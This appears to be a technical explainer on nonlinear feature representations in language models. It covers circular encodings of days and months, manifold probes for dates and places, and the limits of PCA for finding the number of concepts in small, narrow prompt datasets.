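Some concepts don't lie along a line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for such concepts in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* by grouping SAE directions with high cosine similarity. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and applied PCA to the result. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century lay on circles in the right order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first measured how strongly the whole group was active.

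Engels and colleagues call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. They note that a Gaussian always splits into independent parts. Probabilistic PCA models activations as Gaussian, so it can describe the plane that contains a circle, such as the one formed by the days of the week, but not the circle itself. It assigns the highest probability density to the centre, where there is no day of the week.

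Circular plots of the months are related to phantom oscillations. Suppose the similarity between two months depends only on how many months apart they are, and falls off smoothly. The 12 × 12 matrix of similarities then has waves as its eigenvectors, and the two leading components place the months on a perfect circle, even if the 12 activations spread over 11 dimensions. So a circular plot shows that the model treats the year as cyclic, but not that it calculates with a circle. Engels and colleagues tested this separately by intervening on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models did arithmetic with days and months, and found that the models used them.

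Other concepts follow curves that bend through many dimensions. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, describes such a curve as

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d′ f_d′(z)

Here z is the value of the concept (for example, a year), each f is a smooth function of z, each u is a vector in activation space, and d′ is the number of dimensions through which the curve bends. His probe first learns which functions of z a linear readout can predict from the activations, then finds the vectors that encode them.

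Modell applied it to the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books in Llama 2-7b. Several functions of the year could be read from the activations, some more precisely than the year itself. After a rotation, the five leading functions roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. For 17,381 places in the United States, 32 functions picked out many of the states. Steering along the curve for time changed the years the model gave when completing prompts about release dates.

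A single concept can thus take up five or more components, while superposition packs several concepts into one component. Bayesian PCA may therefore keep more or fewer components than there are concepts, and the spectrum alone doesn't show which. Modell's probe addresses this problem well for a concept whose values are known, but he trained it on half of each dataset, which for time meant nearly 15,000 labelled works.

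### Whether a narrow dataset avoids these problems

Someone with a few dozen examples would rarely apply PCA to ordinary text, and a well-chosen dataset avoids several of these difficulties. Recording only the last token's activation for each prompt removes most of the dependence and usually the outliers at the beginning of the text. If the prompts share a template, most superposed concepts are inactive or constant, and subtracting the mean removes the constant ones. Using contrast pairs removes even more of these concepts.

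Curvature also matters less over a short range. For points spread evenly over a full circle, the first component explains 50% of the variance. It explains 84% over half a circle and 98% over a 60-degree arc. A straight line would be a good approximation for songs released within a few years of each other, even though it fails for songs spanning seven decades.

However, the direction is specific to the dataset. The same concept changes along a different direction on another part of the curve, so a line fitted to one decade may fit another poorly. A template can also hold constant parts of the context that vary where the researcher later wants to use the direction.

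Narrowing the dataset helps least with the assumption of equal noise, because there is no reason to expect the remaining differences between prompts, such as length, vocabulary and subject, to add the same variance in every direction. With so few examples, we also can't estimate 4,096 separate noise levels. The first one or two components may still be useful, particularly if they stay nearly the same when the researcher refits PCA to random halves of the prompts. The exact rank is harder to trust. If it rises steadily as she adds prompts of the same kind, she is probably detecting more of a gradually declining spectrum, and a rank chosen from all the prompts has no special meaning.
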